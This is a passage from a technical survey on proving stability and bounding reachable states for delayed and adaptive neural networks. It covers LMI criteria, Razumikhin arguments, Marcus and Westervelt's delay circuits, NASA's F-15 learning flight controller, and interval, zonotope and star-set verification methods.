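The number of unknowns grows from 374 for four neurons, which is manageable, to about 20 million for a thousand. A general-purpose interior-point solver works with a matrix that has one row and one column per unknown. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix for a thousand neurons would take up about 3,400 terabytes.

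The delays in the last two rows are long partly because the guarantee is weak. Vong and colleagues require the state to converge at an exponential rate of at least 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a deviation may take a million time units to shrink to 37% of its initial bound, whereas the slowest neuron on its own would take about 2.2. The table also omits the network's true delay limit, so it ranks the criteria but doesn't show how far the best one falls below that limit.

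Later work on the same problem uses the same format. In *Further analysis of weighted integral inequalities for improved exponential stability analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) use a polynomial of higher degree and test the result on the same small networks. The matrices in their theorem contain just over 500 unknowns for four neurons. In November 2026, Echakroune and colleagues compared their method's delays and number of unknowns with those of eight earlier methods, and published their code so that others can check the entries.

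### Seven criteria with the same answer

A new criterion can look different from an old one and still prove exactly the same things. Xu and Lam (2007), in *On Equivalence and Efficiency of Certain Stability Criteria for Time-Delay Systems*, examined seven published criteria for the linear system

x′ = Ax + A_h x(t−h).

The seven criteria use different functionals and bound the integrals in different ways. Xu and Lam proved that for any A, A_h and maximum delay, either all seven LMIs have a solution or none does. A table of delay bounds would therefore show the same values for all seven criteria.

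The proof converts a solution of one LMI into a solution of another. To go from a larger LMI to the smallest one, Xu and Lam multiply the larger LMI on both sides by a suitable matrix. This eliminates two of its unknown matrices, and the remaining ones combine into a solution of the smallest LMI. For the other direction, they construct the missing matrices from a solution of the smallest LMI.

Because the criteria are equivalent, the extra unknowns only increase the computing time. The smallest of the seven LMIs has 3.5n² + 1.5n unknown matrix entries, and the largest has 8.5n² + 2.5n. With ten state variables (n = 10), these come to 365 and 875. Xu and Lam add that extra unknowns sometimes help when the entries of A and A_h are uncertain.

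Numerical examples don't always help in comparing stability criteria. *Equivalence of stability criteria for time-delay systems* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2010) proved that a 2009 criterion was equivalent to one from 2005, and proved the same for a 2010 criterion designed for uncertain systems.

Both equivalence papers concern linear systems, but one of Vong and colleagues' tables suggests the same redundancy in neural networks. For a two-neuron example, a 2005 criterion with 45 unknowns and a 2006 criterion with 73 certify the same delays to four decimal places at all three values of μ. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the criteria weren't equivalent, but it doesn't prove that they are.

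### Benchmarks that are stable at any delay

A long certified delay may still be a poor result if the system tolerates any delay at all. Reber and Webb found such a case among the standard examples for linear systems that evolve in steps:

x₁(k+1) = 0.6x₁(k) + 0.1x₁(k−τ)

x₂(k+1) = 0.35x₁(k) + 0.7x₂(k) + 0.2x₁(k−τ) + 0.1x₂(k−τ).

The delay τ may change at every step. Five earlier papers used Lyapunov functionals and LMIs to prove stability for delays of up to 10, 12, 13, 15 and 10²² steps. Reber and Webb instead arranged the weights in one 4 × 4 matrix and calculated its spectral radius, the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues. The spectral radius is about 0.822, which is below 1, so the system is stable for every bounded delay.

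Suppose that |x₁| has been at most M and |x₂| at most 3M over the longest delay. Then the next |x₁| is at most 0.7M, and the next |x₂| is at most 0.55M + 0.8 × 3M = 2.95M. With these weights, both bounds shrink whichever past values the delays select.

Reber and Webb obtained a similar result for a system that switches among three control settings. An earlier paper had certified the system as stable for delays of up to two steps, and Reber and Webb proved it stable for any bounded delay.

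The third example of Vong and colleagues, a nonlinear network with two neurons, turns out to be another such case. Its equations are

x₁′ = −2x₁ + f₁ + f₂ + 0.88f₁(t−h) + f₂(t−h)

x₂′ = −2x₂ − f₁ − f₂ + f₁(t−h) + f₂(t−h),

where f₁ has the sign of x₁ and at most 0.4 times its size, and f₂ has the sign of x₂ and at most 0.8 times its size. For μ = 0.9, the certified delay rose from 0.86 with the 2005 criterion to 2.21 with that of Vong and colleagues.

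Razumikhin's method settles the example by hand. Suppose that |x₁| has been at most 1.4M and |x₂| at most M in the recent past. When |x₁| reaches 1.4M, its leak pulls it back at a rate of 2.8M. The other terms can push outward at a rate of at most

(0.56 + 0.8 + 0.49 + 0.8)M = 2.65M,

so |x₁| falls. When |x₂| reaches M, its leak pulls at 2M. The term −f₂ also pulls inward, and the rest push outward at a rate of at most (0.56 + 0.56 + 0.8)M = 1.92M, so |x₂| falls too. Neither step uses the length of the delay or its rate of change, so the network is stable for every bounded delay.

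Requiring a convergence rate of 10⁻⁶, as Vong and colleagues do, hardly changes this. With the same weights, the argument gives that rate for all delays up to 50,000. The criteria did improve, from 0.86 to 2.21, but on this network even the best of them gives a much weaker result than an argument of a few lines.

### Where the sharper criteria do better

Simple tests of this kind treat every connection as if it pushed in the worst direction, so they fail on many stable systems. In Vong and colleagues' four-neuron example, for instance, the test fails because the connections between the third and fourth neurons are too strong. In their first example, a two-neuron network with a delay of at most 1, the test succeeds but guarantees less than half the convergence rate.

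| Example | Quantity, and limit on the delay's rate of change | Vong and colleagues' criterion | Simple test by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, two neurons | Convergence rate for delays up to 1, μ = 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| Second, four neurons | Longest delay, μ = 0.5 | 4.21 | Fails |
| Third, two neurons | Longest delay, μ = 0.9 | 2.21 | Any bounded delay |

Reber and Webb report that their own test fails on a second linear system, in which one variable keeps 0.9 of its present value and subtracts 0.1 of its delayed value. The test fails because it ignores the minus sign, so the two weights add up to 1. One of the earlier LMI papers had already proved this system stable for delays of up to 961 million steps.

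It therefore makes sense to try the simple test first, because it takes little computation. According to Reber and Webb, its running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons times the number of nonzero weights. If the simple test fails, an LMI may still succeed.

The search for sharper inequalities has also produced results that don't depend on the choice of examples. Gyurkovics and Takács arranged a family of LMIs in a hierarchy and proved that each step up certifies every delay that the previous step does. They tested it on a standard linear example:

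x₁′ = −2x₁ − x₁(t−τ), x₂′ = −0.9x₂ − x₁(t−τ) − x₂(t−τ).

The exact delay limit for this system is τ ≈ 6.17258. The first variable settles at any delay because its leak outweighs its feedback. The second can then lose stability only when ω = √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.436 and cos(ωτ) = −0.9, which gives the limit. With 16 unknowns, the hierarchy certifies delays up to 6.05932, within 2% of the limit. With 32 unknowns it reaches 6.16893, and with 61 it matches the limit to five decimals.

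Better theory can also reduce the number of unknowns. In another of their examples, the exact limit is about 1.7178. An earlier criterion certified 1.5954 using 59 unknowns, while theirs certified 1.7122 using 32.

Gyurkovics and Takács did not prove that their bounds always approach the exact limit. *On the necessity of sufficient LMI conditions for time-delay systems* gave such a proof in 2022 for the related hierarchy based on Legendre polynomials. If a linear system with a constant delay is stable, some finite order of the hierarchy will show it. *Stability criteria of linear delay differential systems based on fundamental matrix* (2024) gives exact conditions that instead use integrals of the system's response to simple starting states. Researchers can therefore measure how conservative a criterion is for linear systems by comparing it with the exact stability limit as well as with other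 criteria.

This is rarely possible for nonlinear networks, but researchers can try other methods. In *Quadratic Bendixson criterion for delay systems*, Anikushin and Romanov (2026) present software for a method that examines how the linear part of a delayed system responds at every frequency. They write that frequency methods often give better results than methods that look more specialised. They use theirs to look for evidence that small areas shrink as the system evolves, which is close to 2-contraction. The method relies on numerical approximation, so a full proof also needs guaranteed limits on the errors.

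The examples also show why not every gap should be attributed to conservatism. A wide gap between the delays for which a method establishes global stability and the delay at which local stability ends often means that the network's behavior changes in between. For example, the network may still settle from initial histories near the equilibrium but oscillate from distant ones, and then no correct criterion could close the gap.

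### What the 2014 review left open

In 2014, Zhang and colleagues ended their review with seven directions for future work, several of which concern the problems above. They wrote that researchers had reduced conservatism but made the conditions complicated, with too many parameters. They asked for less conservative results that require a reasonable amount of computation, and for ways to remove redundant unknowns. Xu and Lam had raised the redundancy problem seven years earlier.

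The review also lists exact conditions for delayed networks as an open problem. At the time, researchers had an exact condition only for two neurons with a constant delay. For networks with several equilibria, such as memory networks, the review calls for more stability criteria, including results on the size and exact boundaries of the basins of attraction. The remaining directions cover networks whose activities must stay positive, networks with added features such as spikes or random disturbances, and large networks with other connection patterns.

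Most of the seven directions involve proving theorems about more equations or under weaker assumptions. None involves measurements on a physical circuit or tests on a trained network. This is reasonable work for mathematicians, but it would not show an engineer whether the standard examples resemble any network in use.

### Shared benchmarks and a small circle of authors

The 2014 review cites more than 320 works, although LMIs had entered the subject only about twelve years earlier.

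The comparisons, however, come from a fairly small group. The rival criteria in Vong and colleagues' three tables come from nine earlier papers, five of which have Y. He as an author. Of their 39 references, eight appeared in the IEEE's journal on neural networks (under its old or new name) and six in the control journal *Automatica*. Most of the rest are from journals of control, circuits, applied mathematics and physics, and none is from a machine-learning conference. The list reflects where one group looked for related work, so it doesn't show how often researchers who verify trained networks cite these criteria.

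If the theorem and the calculation are correct, each entry in a table of delay bounds is a proved statement. Tuning a criterion to a familiar example therefore can't make a false claim about that example look true, an advantage that shared benchmarks lack in machine learning.

The ranking of the criteria is less reliable than the table entries. In the table for Vong and colleagues' third example, a criterion from 2008 certifies a longer delay than one from 2007 when μ is 0.77 (3.44 against 3.27), but the order reverses when μ is 0.9 (1.09 against 1.15). Two papers could thus use the same network with different values of μ and reach opposite conclusions about which criterion is better. A proved hierarchy avoids this problem because its ordering holds for every system it covers.

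### What a simulation adds to a proof

A stability theorem covers every starting history, set of activation functions and pattern of delays that meets its assumptions, but a simulation follows only one of each. Vong and colleagues simulated their four-neuron network with scaled tanh functions and the delay 2.8674 + 0.8 sin t, starting from the values −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The delay changes at a rate of at most 0.8 and peaks at 3.6674, the longest delay that their theorem certifies for that bound on the rate (μ = 0.8).

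If the theorem is right, the plotted trajectory has to converge, so the plot is a check for mistakes such as a wrong sign in the proof or a typing error in the code. One converging trajectory can't establish stability, because a trajectory with a different starting point or pattern of delays might still diverge. Echakroune and colleagues nevertheless describe a converging trajectory as "confirming the system's stability".

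A simulation can, however, show what the theorem leaves open, including how long the network takes to settle from a given start and how far the state strays before then. The theorem guarantees only a convergence rate of 10⁻⁶, so a plot gives a better idea of the speed from that start. The size of the excursion matters if a component has a voltage limit.

Simulations are most informative at delays outside the certified range, where a lasting oscillation would put an upper limit on the delays that any criterion could certify. Vong and colleagues plot no trajectories for delays beyond the certified one.

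Reber and Webb simulate a network that fails their test. It has two neurons that update in steps. One excites the other, which inhibits it in return, and each keeps 0.6 of its activity from one step to the next. Without delays the network is barely stable, with small deviations shrinking by about 4% per step. The spectral radius in their test is 1.35, well above the limit of 1. When they added delays of one to three steps, the simulated network became unstable, which failing the test could not have shown on its own.

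## Tests on electronic circuits and aircraft

A simulation solves the equation used in the proof, so it cannot show whether a real network obeys that equation. Marcus and Westervelt tested this in the late 1980s by building small networks from amplifiers with adjustable delays. In the 2000s, NASA flew a fighter aircraft with a neural network that changed its own weights in flight, but the proofs for that system covered much less of what mattered than the proofs for the circuits did.

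### Mapping basins of attraction

Marcus and Westervelt, in *Basins of Attraction for Electronic Neural Networks*, describe a circuit of eight amplifiers with S-shaped responses. Resistors of R = 100 kΩ linked the amplifiers, and each link could be positive, negative or absent. With input capacitors of C = 10 nF, the time scale RC was 1 ms. Each neuron also contained a charge-coupled device, a chip that delayed the neuron's output voltage by a set time between 0.4 and 8 ms.

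Marcus and Westervelt mapped a basin of attraction using electronic switches that opened the feedback loop, charged each capacitor to a chosen voltage and closed the loop again. An oscilloscope then lit a point if the circuit ended up in the state of interest. They repeated this while sweeping two of the starting voltages, which gave a picture of a two-dimensional slice through the basin.

With weights set to store three or four patterns, the circuit always settled on a stored pattern or its mirror image, in which every sign is reversed. Hopfield's theorem guarantees that a symmetric circuit settles, but it does not cover the shape of the basins. The basins were irregular with three or more patterns, so the circuit did not always recall the pattern closest to its starting state.

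### The critical delay at high gain

When Marcus and Westervelt added delay, some symmetric circuits began to oscillate. This happened only in "frustrated" circuits, which contain a loop whose connection signs multiply to a negative number. Three neurons that inhibit one another are the simplest case. Each connection favours opposite outputs, but at least two of the three outputs must have the same sign. At a delay of 0.48 RC, one of two nearly identical starting states led to a steady state and the other to a lasting oscillation. At 0.61 RC, the basin of the oscillation was larger.

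Their later paper gives a formula for the delay at which this basin vanishes when the gain is very high. Measure time in units of the circuit's relaxation time, and scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1 at each neuron. Let λmax and λmin be the largest and most negative eigenvalues of the weight matrix, with λmax positive and smaller than |λmin|. For oscillations in which all neurons switch at the same moment, the critical delay is

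τ = −ln(1 + λmax/λmin).

The formula comes from working out whether neurons that are slightly out of step will synchronize again. At very high gain, every output is either 1 or −1. Suppose three mutually inhibiting neurons cross zero together on the way up. Their outputs from before the crossing keep driving them up for a time τ, to a value of 1 − e^(−τ). Their input then reverses, and they return to zero after a further time ln(2 − e^(−τ)).

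Now let the neurons differ slightly, in proportion to the eigenvector of λmax. The leak shrinks the differences, but a neuron that crosses zero early also switches its output early, which feeds part of the difference back. From one crossing to the next, the differences grow or shrink by the factor

(e^(−τ) + 2r)/(2 − e^(−τ)), where r = λmax/|λmin|.

The factor is below 1 when e^(−τ) < 1 − r, which gives the formula. Three mutually inhibiting neurons have λmax = 1/2 and λmin = −1, so their critical delay is the ln 2 mentioned earlier. At shorter delays, the neurons drift out of step and the circuit settles.

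For n neurons that all inhibit one another, the formula becomes ln((n − 1)/(n − 2)). Since extra connections make each capacitor charge faster, the relaxation time is RC/(n − 1). Converting the predictions to units of RC makes them comparable with the earlier measurements.

| Mutually inhibiting neurons | Predicted critical delay, in RC | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | Oscillates at 0.48 and 0.61 |
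| 4 | 0.14 | Critical delay above 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.07 | Critical delay below 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.022 | Critical delay below 0.033 |

Marcus and Westervelt measured the critical delay for each group size by shortening the delay until the oscillation stopped. They plotted the results, but the limits in the table come from values stated in their text. All four cases agree with the formula. With the stated components, the delay chips could not go below 0.4 RC, and the first paper does not explain how the circuit reached the shorter delays. The observed period fits less well. Marcus and Westervelt report a period of roughly twice the delay, but the calculation above gives about three times the delay for three neurons near the critical value and approaches twice the delay only when the delay is long.

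### Rings and missing connections

Marcus and Westervelt found that among symmetric rings, in which each neuron connects only to its two neighbours, only frustrated rings with an odd number of neurons oscillate, a result they call "rather surprising". In all other symmetric rings, λmax is at least as large as |λmin|, so the formula gives no finite critical delay. For a frustrated ring with an odd number N of neurons, the critical delay is −ln(1 − cos(π/N)), which is 0.69 for three neurons, 1.66 for five and 2.31 for seven. Longer rings of this kind therefore tolerate more delay, unlike groups of mutually inhibiting neurons, which tolerate less as they grow.

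They report that experiments agreed very well with this result. In their first paper, however, they found no lasting oscillation in frustrated loops of more than three neurons, even at delays of 8 RC, or 16 relaxation times. The later paper does not explain the difference. The first search may have missed the oscillation because its basin of attraction was small.

The experiments also suggested that removing connections can repair a memory circuit. A fully connected network of eight neurons with three stored patterns developed large basins for oscillation at a delay of 0.4 RC. When Marcus and Westervelt removed about 15% of the connections at random, these basins disappeared and the circuit worked as a memory again. Removing connections helps because it breaks up the densely connected groups that oscillate most easily. A fully connected group of five neurons has ten connections, so if each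 connection survives with probability 0.6, only 0.6% of such groups remain intact.

Marcus and Westervelt derived the low-gain limit from linear analysis and state that this does not prove global stability, which they supported with simulations and circuit tests. At high gain, no symmetric network with λmax at least as large as |λmin| oscillated in their experiments and simulations at delays below about ten relaxation times, but they did not prove this in general. They also assumed that all neurons had the same gain and delay, and thought that widely varying delays might prevent the oscillation.

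### A chaotic circuit with three neurons

Asymmetric connections can produce chaos, in which the motion never repeats and tiny differences between starting states grow. Marcus and Westervelt built an asymmetric circuit of three neurons and delayed the output of only one. At delays below 0.64 ms, the voltages traced a simple repeating loop. As the delay grew, the period of the loop doubled, and above 0.97 ms the circuit showed both periodic and chaotic motion.

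They related this behaviour to the Mackey–Glass equation, a delay equation that becomes chaotic when its feedback rises with the signal and then falls. Each amplifier's output only rises with its input, but asymmetric connections can combine excitatory and inhibitory paths to produce feedback that rises and then falls. They conjectured that symmetric connections cannot produce chaos, even with delay.

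These experiments are strong evidence that the delay equation describes such circuits. An engineer can measure each resistance, capacitance, gain and delay separately, then calculate the critical delay without fitting any constant to the observed oscillations. A wrong equation would be unlikely to predict both the thresholds and the difference between odd and even rings. The main limitation is that the circuit had only eight neurons.

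### The F-15 network that learned from flight data

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The test aircraft was a modified F-15 with canards, small movable wings ahead of the main ones. The project developed two versions, with different neural networks.

The first version used stored values for how strongly the aircraft responds to changes in its angle and control surfaces. An algorithm estimated the true values in flight, and a network called a Dynamic Cell Structure learned the differences between the stored and estimated values. In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, Yerramalla (2005) used Lyapunov theory to prove that learning in this and two other types of network converges within a bounded time if the training data do not change. The proof covers the network's learning, not the aircraft's motion.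 The pilot needs the network most when a failure changes the data, but the proof no longer applies then.

To monitor a network learning from changing data, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested four "Lyapunov-like" functions on data from an F-15 simulator in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. The functions measure how far the network's internal map is from the data it is learning. Five seconds into each run, the simulator either jammed a stabilator (a movable tail surface that controls pitch and roll) or removed half of an aileron (a wing surface that controls roll). All four functions spiked at the failure. They fell back close to zero in about 2.5 seconds with the jammed stabilator and took longer with the damaged aileron.

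Unlike true Lyapunov functions, these functions are not proven to decrease once the data change, so they serve as error gauges. They can show that the network has not yet learned the new data, but a low reading does not prove that the aircraft is stable or that the error will stay low. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) therefore calls the stability of learning a "heuristic measure of reliability". According to *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006), the monitors suit a network that receives a new data point in every control cycle, but would not be effective for one that learns from a buffer of stored data.

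The Dynamic Cell Structure flew in the summer of 2003 but did not control the aircraft. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the aircraft recorded the network's output and sent it to the ground without passing it to the controller. The flights therefore tested what the network learned, but not whether the aircraft would be stable with the network in the loop.

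The flights included a useful test of the system's learning. Engineers had mistakenly calculated the stored values for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the mistake after flights in 1999 and later left it in place to see whether the system could identify and correct it. In flight, the estimation algorithm changed one of the stored pitch values by more than 50%. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections into a simulation, the predicted pilot rating improved by more than two points on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10.

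### Flights with a network in control

In 2006, NASA let a different network, a simplified "sigma-pi" network, adjust the controls in flight. It added a weighted sum of flight signals to the controller's commands and changed each weight W according to the rule

W′ = −G(UB + L|U|W).

Here B is the input that the weight multiplies, U is the correction from ordinary feedback, and G sets the learning speed. The term with L pulls the weight back toward zero. If |B| never exceeds b, this pull outweighs the learning term whenever |W| is above b/L, so the weight stays bounded. It can still keep changing as B and the sign of U change.

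Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded weights and a bounded tracking error, the gap between the aircraft's actual and desired response. They don't give the size of either bound. A bounded error may still be too large for a pilot, and the weights may keep changing within their bound instead of settling.

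The proof also does not cover computer faults. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers worried most about a sudden, sustained false command. Their first safeguard switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded set limits. In one simulation it acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A second safeguard, which limited how far the network's commands could move quickly in one direction, kept the peak at about 2.3 g. This protection did not depend on whether the network's learning was stable.

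In flight, the engineers simulated two kinds of damage. They reversed the canards' normal response to the aircraft's angle, which made the aircraft less stable, or froze the left stabilator. Two pilots then tried to hold a precise position beside another aircraft. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report these Cooper–Harper ratings:

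| Simulated failure | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard response reversed at half strength | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stabilator frozen at its normal position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator frozen 2° away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Stabilator frozen 4° away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

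The network helped both pilots with the canard failure, but its effect on the stabilator failures was mixed. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, Pilot A first gave a rating of 5 and then a 3 on a later flight, both times without the network. Bomben and colleagues compare the 5 to a later 3 given with the network on and call the change a marked improvement, but the pilot's own learning explains it equally well.

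Measurements of stability gave a clearer result. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* analyses flights with stronger canard failures. When the canard response was reversed at 1.5 times its normal strength, the pitch control loop could tolerate an 18% fall in gain before becoming unstable with the network off, and a 44% fall with it on. The phase margin, which is the extra lag a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable, rose from 17° to 46°. Because the loop also became faster, the delay it could tolerate rose by a smaller proportion, from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds.

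Bosworth calculated these margins by treating the weights as constant, but in flight they kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, especially after the larger failures. A second round of rapid stick movements drove one weight to its preset limit and raised the gain of the control loop. The higher gain reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have caused vibrations in the airframe. The weights stayed bounded, as the proof required, but did not settle to constant values.

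Pilot B gave ratings of 7 because, with the stabilator frozen, the aircraft developed a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rocking. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to a weight that fed roll motion into the pitch control. In their model, a larger adjustment to another weight restored a normal roll response. The network had not made that adjustment because the engineers had programmed it to ignore errors below a threshold, and the roll errors stayed below it even while the aircraft oscillated. A lower threshold would let the network respond, but could also make it too sensitive.

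## Bounds on reachable states, from ellipsoids to trained networks

The proof behind NASA's flight controller showed that the tracking error stays bounded, but the engineers gave no figure for the bound. An engineer can get one by estimating the reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from given starting states under given disturbances. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the engineer looks for a larger set that contains it. If this larger set includes no dangerous state, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. If it does include one, the analysis is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state.

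Control theorists usually look for one ellipsoid that no trajectory can leave, while computer scientists who verify trained networks more often compute a separate set for each time step.

### The ellipsoid bound

Suppose that the disturbance w never exceeds w̄ in size. Find a function V that is never negative and a number α > 0 such that, along every trajectory,

V′ + αV − αw²/w̄² ≤ 0.

Since w² is at most w̄², this gives V′ ≤ α(1 − V), so V falls whenever it is above 1. If V starts at zero, V(t) ≤ 1 − e^(−αt), which never exceeds 1. With V = xᵀPx, the states where V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and a larger P gives a smaller ellipsoid. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays there, and one that starts outside approaches it.

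Take the neuron x′ = −x + 0.5 tanh(x) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, and let V = px². Because x tanh(x) is at most x², V′ is at most −px² + 2pxw. The condition therefore holds if

−p(1 − α)x² + 2pxw − 100αw² ≤ 0

for every x and w, which is true exactly when p ≤ 100α(1 − α). The best choice is α = 0.5, which allows p = 25. Then 25x² ≤ 1, so |x| never exceeds 0.2.

The true limit is slightly lower, at about 0.197. The worst disturbance is a constant 0.1, which drives the neuron toward the solution of x = 0.5 tanh(x) + 0.1. The proven bound is higher because the proof treats tanh(x) as if it could be as large as x.

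A poor choice of α gives a looser bound. With α = 0.1, the largest allowed p is 9 and the bound rises to 0.33. In a network, α multiplies the unknown matrix P, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) only after the engineer fixes α. Engineers usually solve the LMI for many values of α and keep the smallest ellipsoid.

Ellipsoids also fit large networks badly. If n unconnected copies of this neuron each receive their own disturbance, the reachable states fill a box that extends 0.197 from zero along each axis. Any ellipsoid that contains the corners of the box must extend at least √n times as far as the box along at least one axis. For 100 neurons, the ellipsoid must reach about 2 along that axis, while the box reaches about 0.2. An engineer can reduce the error by computing several ellipsoids of different shapes and keeping only the states that lie in all of them.

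### Adding delay and random jumps

If the neuron's feedback arrives late, V must also include the recent past. For x′ = −x + 0.5 tanh(x(t−τ)) + w, a suitable functional is

V = px² + q∫ e^(−α(t−s)) x(s)² ds, with s running from t−τ to t.

The exponential factor gives older values less weight. It also makes the derivative of the integral contain a term that cancels the integral's share of αV. With the best choice of q, the condition becomes

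p ≤ 100α(2 − α − e^(ατ/2)).

For τ = 0 this gives the earlier bound of 0.2. The bound rises to 0.25 for τ = 1 and to 0.40 for τ = 5, although the true limit is still 0.197.

Razumikhin's method does better here. Suppose |x| has never exceeded 0.2 and now reaches it. The leak pulls x back toward zero at a rate of 0.2, while the delayed feedback and the disturbance together push it outward at a rate of at most 0.199, so |x| cannot exceed 0.2. This argument holds for every delay. As with stability, Krasovskii's method is more useful when inhibitory feedback makes safety depend on the length of the delay.

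Xu, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Reachable set estimation for Markovian jump neural networks with time-varying delays*, combined delay with random jumps between modes. They start the network at zero, assume a known peak for the disturbance, and look for the smallest "ellipsoid-like" set that contains the states. Their network evolves in steps, for which the ellipsoid condition takes the form

V(k+1) ≤ aV(k) + (1 − a)w²/w̄², with a between 0 and 1.

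If V is at most 1 at one step, it is at most 1 at the next. The paper's condition depends on the delay's upper and lower limits. A second version allows for partly known jump probabilities. One of the paper's examples is a network of genes that regulate one another.

In *Reachable Set Estimation for Markovian Jump Neutral-Type Neural Networks with Time-Varying Delays* (2022), Jiang, Xia and colleagues extend the method to neutral-type networks, in which the rate of change also depends on past rates of change. They divide the delay interval into pieces and add triple integrals to V. Tian and colleagues returned to networks that evolve in steps and tightened the estimate with a summation version of the Wirtinger-based inequality. They illustrate the estimate with one numerical example.

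### What the bound guarantees for a single run

Xu et al. and Jiang et al. both describe their result as a set that bounds all trajectories. For a network with random jumps, the strength of that guarantee depends on whether the proof averages over the possible next modes, as the usual conditions for Markovian jumps do. If the inequality above holds only after averaging, it implies only that the expected value of V is at most 1. The probability that V exceeds 10 at a given time is then at most 10%, but an individual run can leave the ellipsoid.

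A single run of the neuron with a recurring fault can stray far from the long-run average. If tanh(x) is replaced with x, as a sector-bound proof allows, the neuron follows x′ = −2x + w normally and x′ = 0.5x + w during a fault. Faults arrive at rate 1 and end at rate 1.5. With w held at 0.1, the long-run mean of x² is 0.18. But a fault that lasts 6 time units takes x from zero to 0.2(e³ − 1), or about 3.8, where x² is about 80 times its mean. Only one fault in about 8,100 lasts that long, or about one every 13,500 time units, so a short test would probably miss an excursion that a machine running for years might encounter.

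In the actual neuron, tanh levels off and keeps x below about 1.44 even if the fault never ends. The averaged proof does not use this fact, so its bound on the mean does not limit the worst run.

A Lyapunov proof that covers every run needs a single V that satisfies the inequality in every mode, as in the proofs for arbitrary switching. The averaged bound is enough when the harm, such as wasted energy, depends on typical deviations. If one large deviation can destroy the machine, the engineer needs either the stricter proof or a bound on the probability that the state leaves the safe region at any time during the machine's use.

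### Pushing a set through the network

The second method starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the step from that new set. It needs no Lyapunov function. Versions of this method differ mainly in the shape of the sets.

**Intervals** give each neuron a lower and an upper limit. A neuron's input is largest when every signal with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every signal with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The smallest input comes from the opposite choice. Since the activation function never decreases, applying it to these two inputs gives the limits for the output. This calculation is fast, but it ignores relationships between signals. If two signals both lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal, their difference is 0, but intervals allow anything from −1 to 1.

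**Zonotopes** keep track of such connections between signals. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Two equal signals share the same multipliers, so their difference is exactly zero. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another without error. Nonlinear activation functions bend the set, so the method approximates the result with a new zonotope and adds vectors to cover the error.

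**Star sets** also use a centre and directions, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain the multipliers. This suits the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's input can have either sign, an exact method splits the set in two, so a layer of n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces, or about a million for 20 neurons. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) notes that exact star sets are often infeasible for very large networks. An approximate version avoids splitting by keeping one larger set, and a relaxed version saves more time by allowing a still larger set.

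**Linear bounds** place each output between two linear functions of the network's inputs. They are quick to compute on graphics processors. When they are too loose to settle a question, verification software splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each.

### How errors accumulate

In a recurrent network, the set computed at one step is the input to the next, so any excess feeds back. Consider two neurons that update in steps:

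x₁(k+1) = tanh(0.636x₁(k) − 0.636x₂(k))

x₂(k+1) = tanh(0.636x₁(k) + 0.636x₂(k)).

The weights turn the state by 45° and shorten it by about 10%, and tanh can only shorten it further. Every trajectory therefore converges to zero. Let both neurons start between −0.01 and 0.01, and follow the set with intervals:

| Step | Actual size of either neuron's state | Limit from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most 0.01 | 0.01 |
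| 10 | At most 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 20 | At most 0.002 | 0.64 |
| Long run | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0.73 |

The starting set is a square, and one step shrinks and tilts it. Intervals can describe only an upright square, so the interval method encloses the tilted square in a larger upright one, which adds corners. The next step tilts this larger square, and enclosing it adds corners again. The bound grows by about 27% per step until tanh levels off. Zonotopes avoid nearly all of this growth because they can rotate with the state.

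Another remedy is to cut the starting square into smaller squares and follow each one separately. With 144 pieces, each one is still no larger than the original square after ten steps. Twenty steps require about 15,000 pieces. The number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, and faster in networks with more neurons.

An ellipsoid is enough for this example, because the function V = x₁² + x₂² falls by at least 19% per step, which proves convergence. In general, a Lyapunov function gives a bound that holds for all time, and the amount of computation does not depend on how long the network runs. But someone must first find the function, and the ellipsoid it gives does not change over time, so it may be far too large just after the start.

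Sets computed step by step give guarantees only up to a chosen horizon. Within that horizon, they can establish properties that an ellipsoid around an equilibrium cannot, such as whether a robot reaches its goal in six seconds without touching an obstacle. They also work for an unstable system if the horizon is short enough. An engineer can combine the two methods by computing the sets until one lies inside an ellipsoid that no trajectory leaves.

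### From jump networks to trained ones

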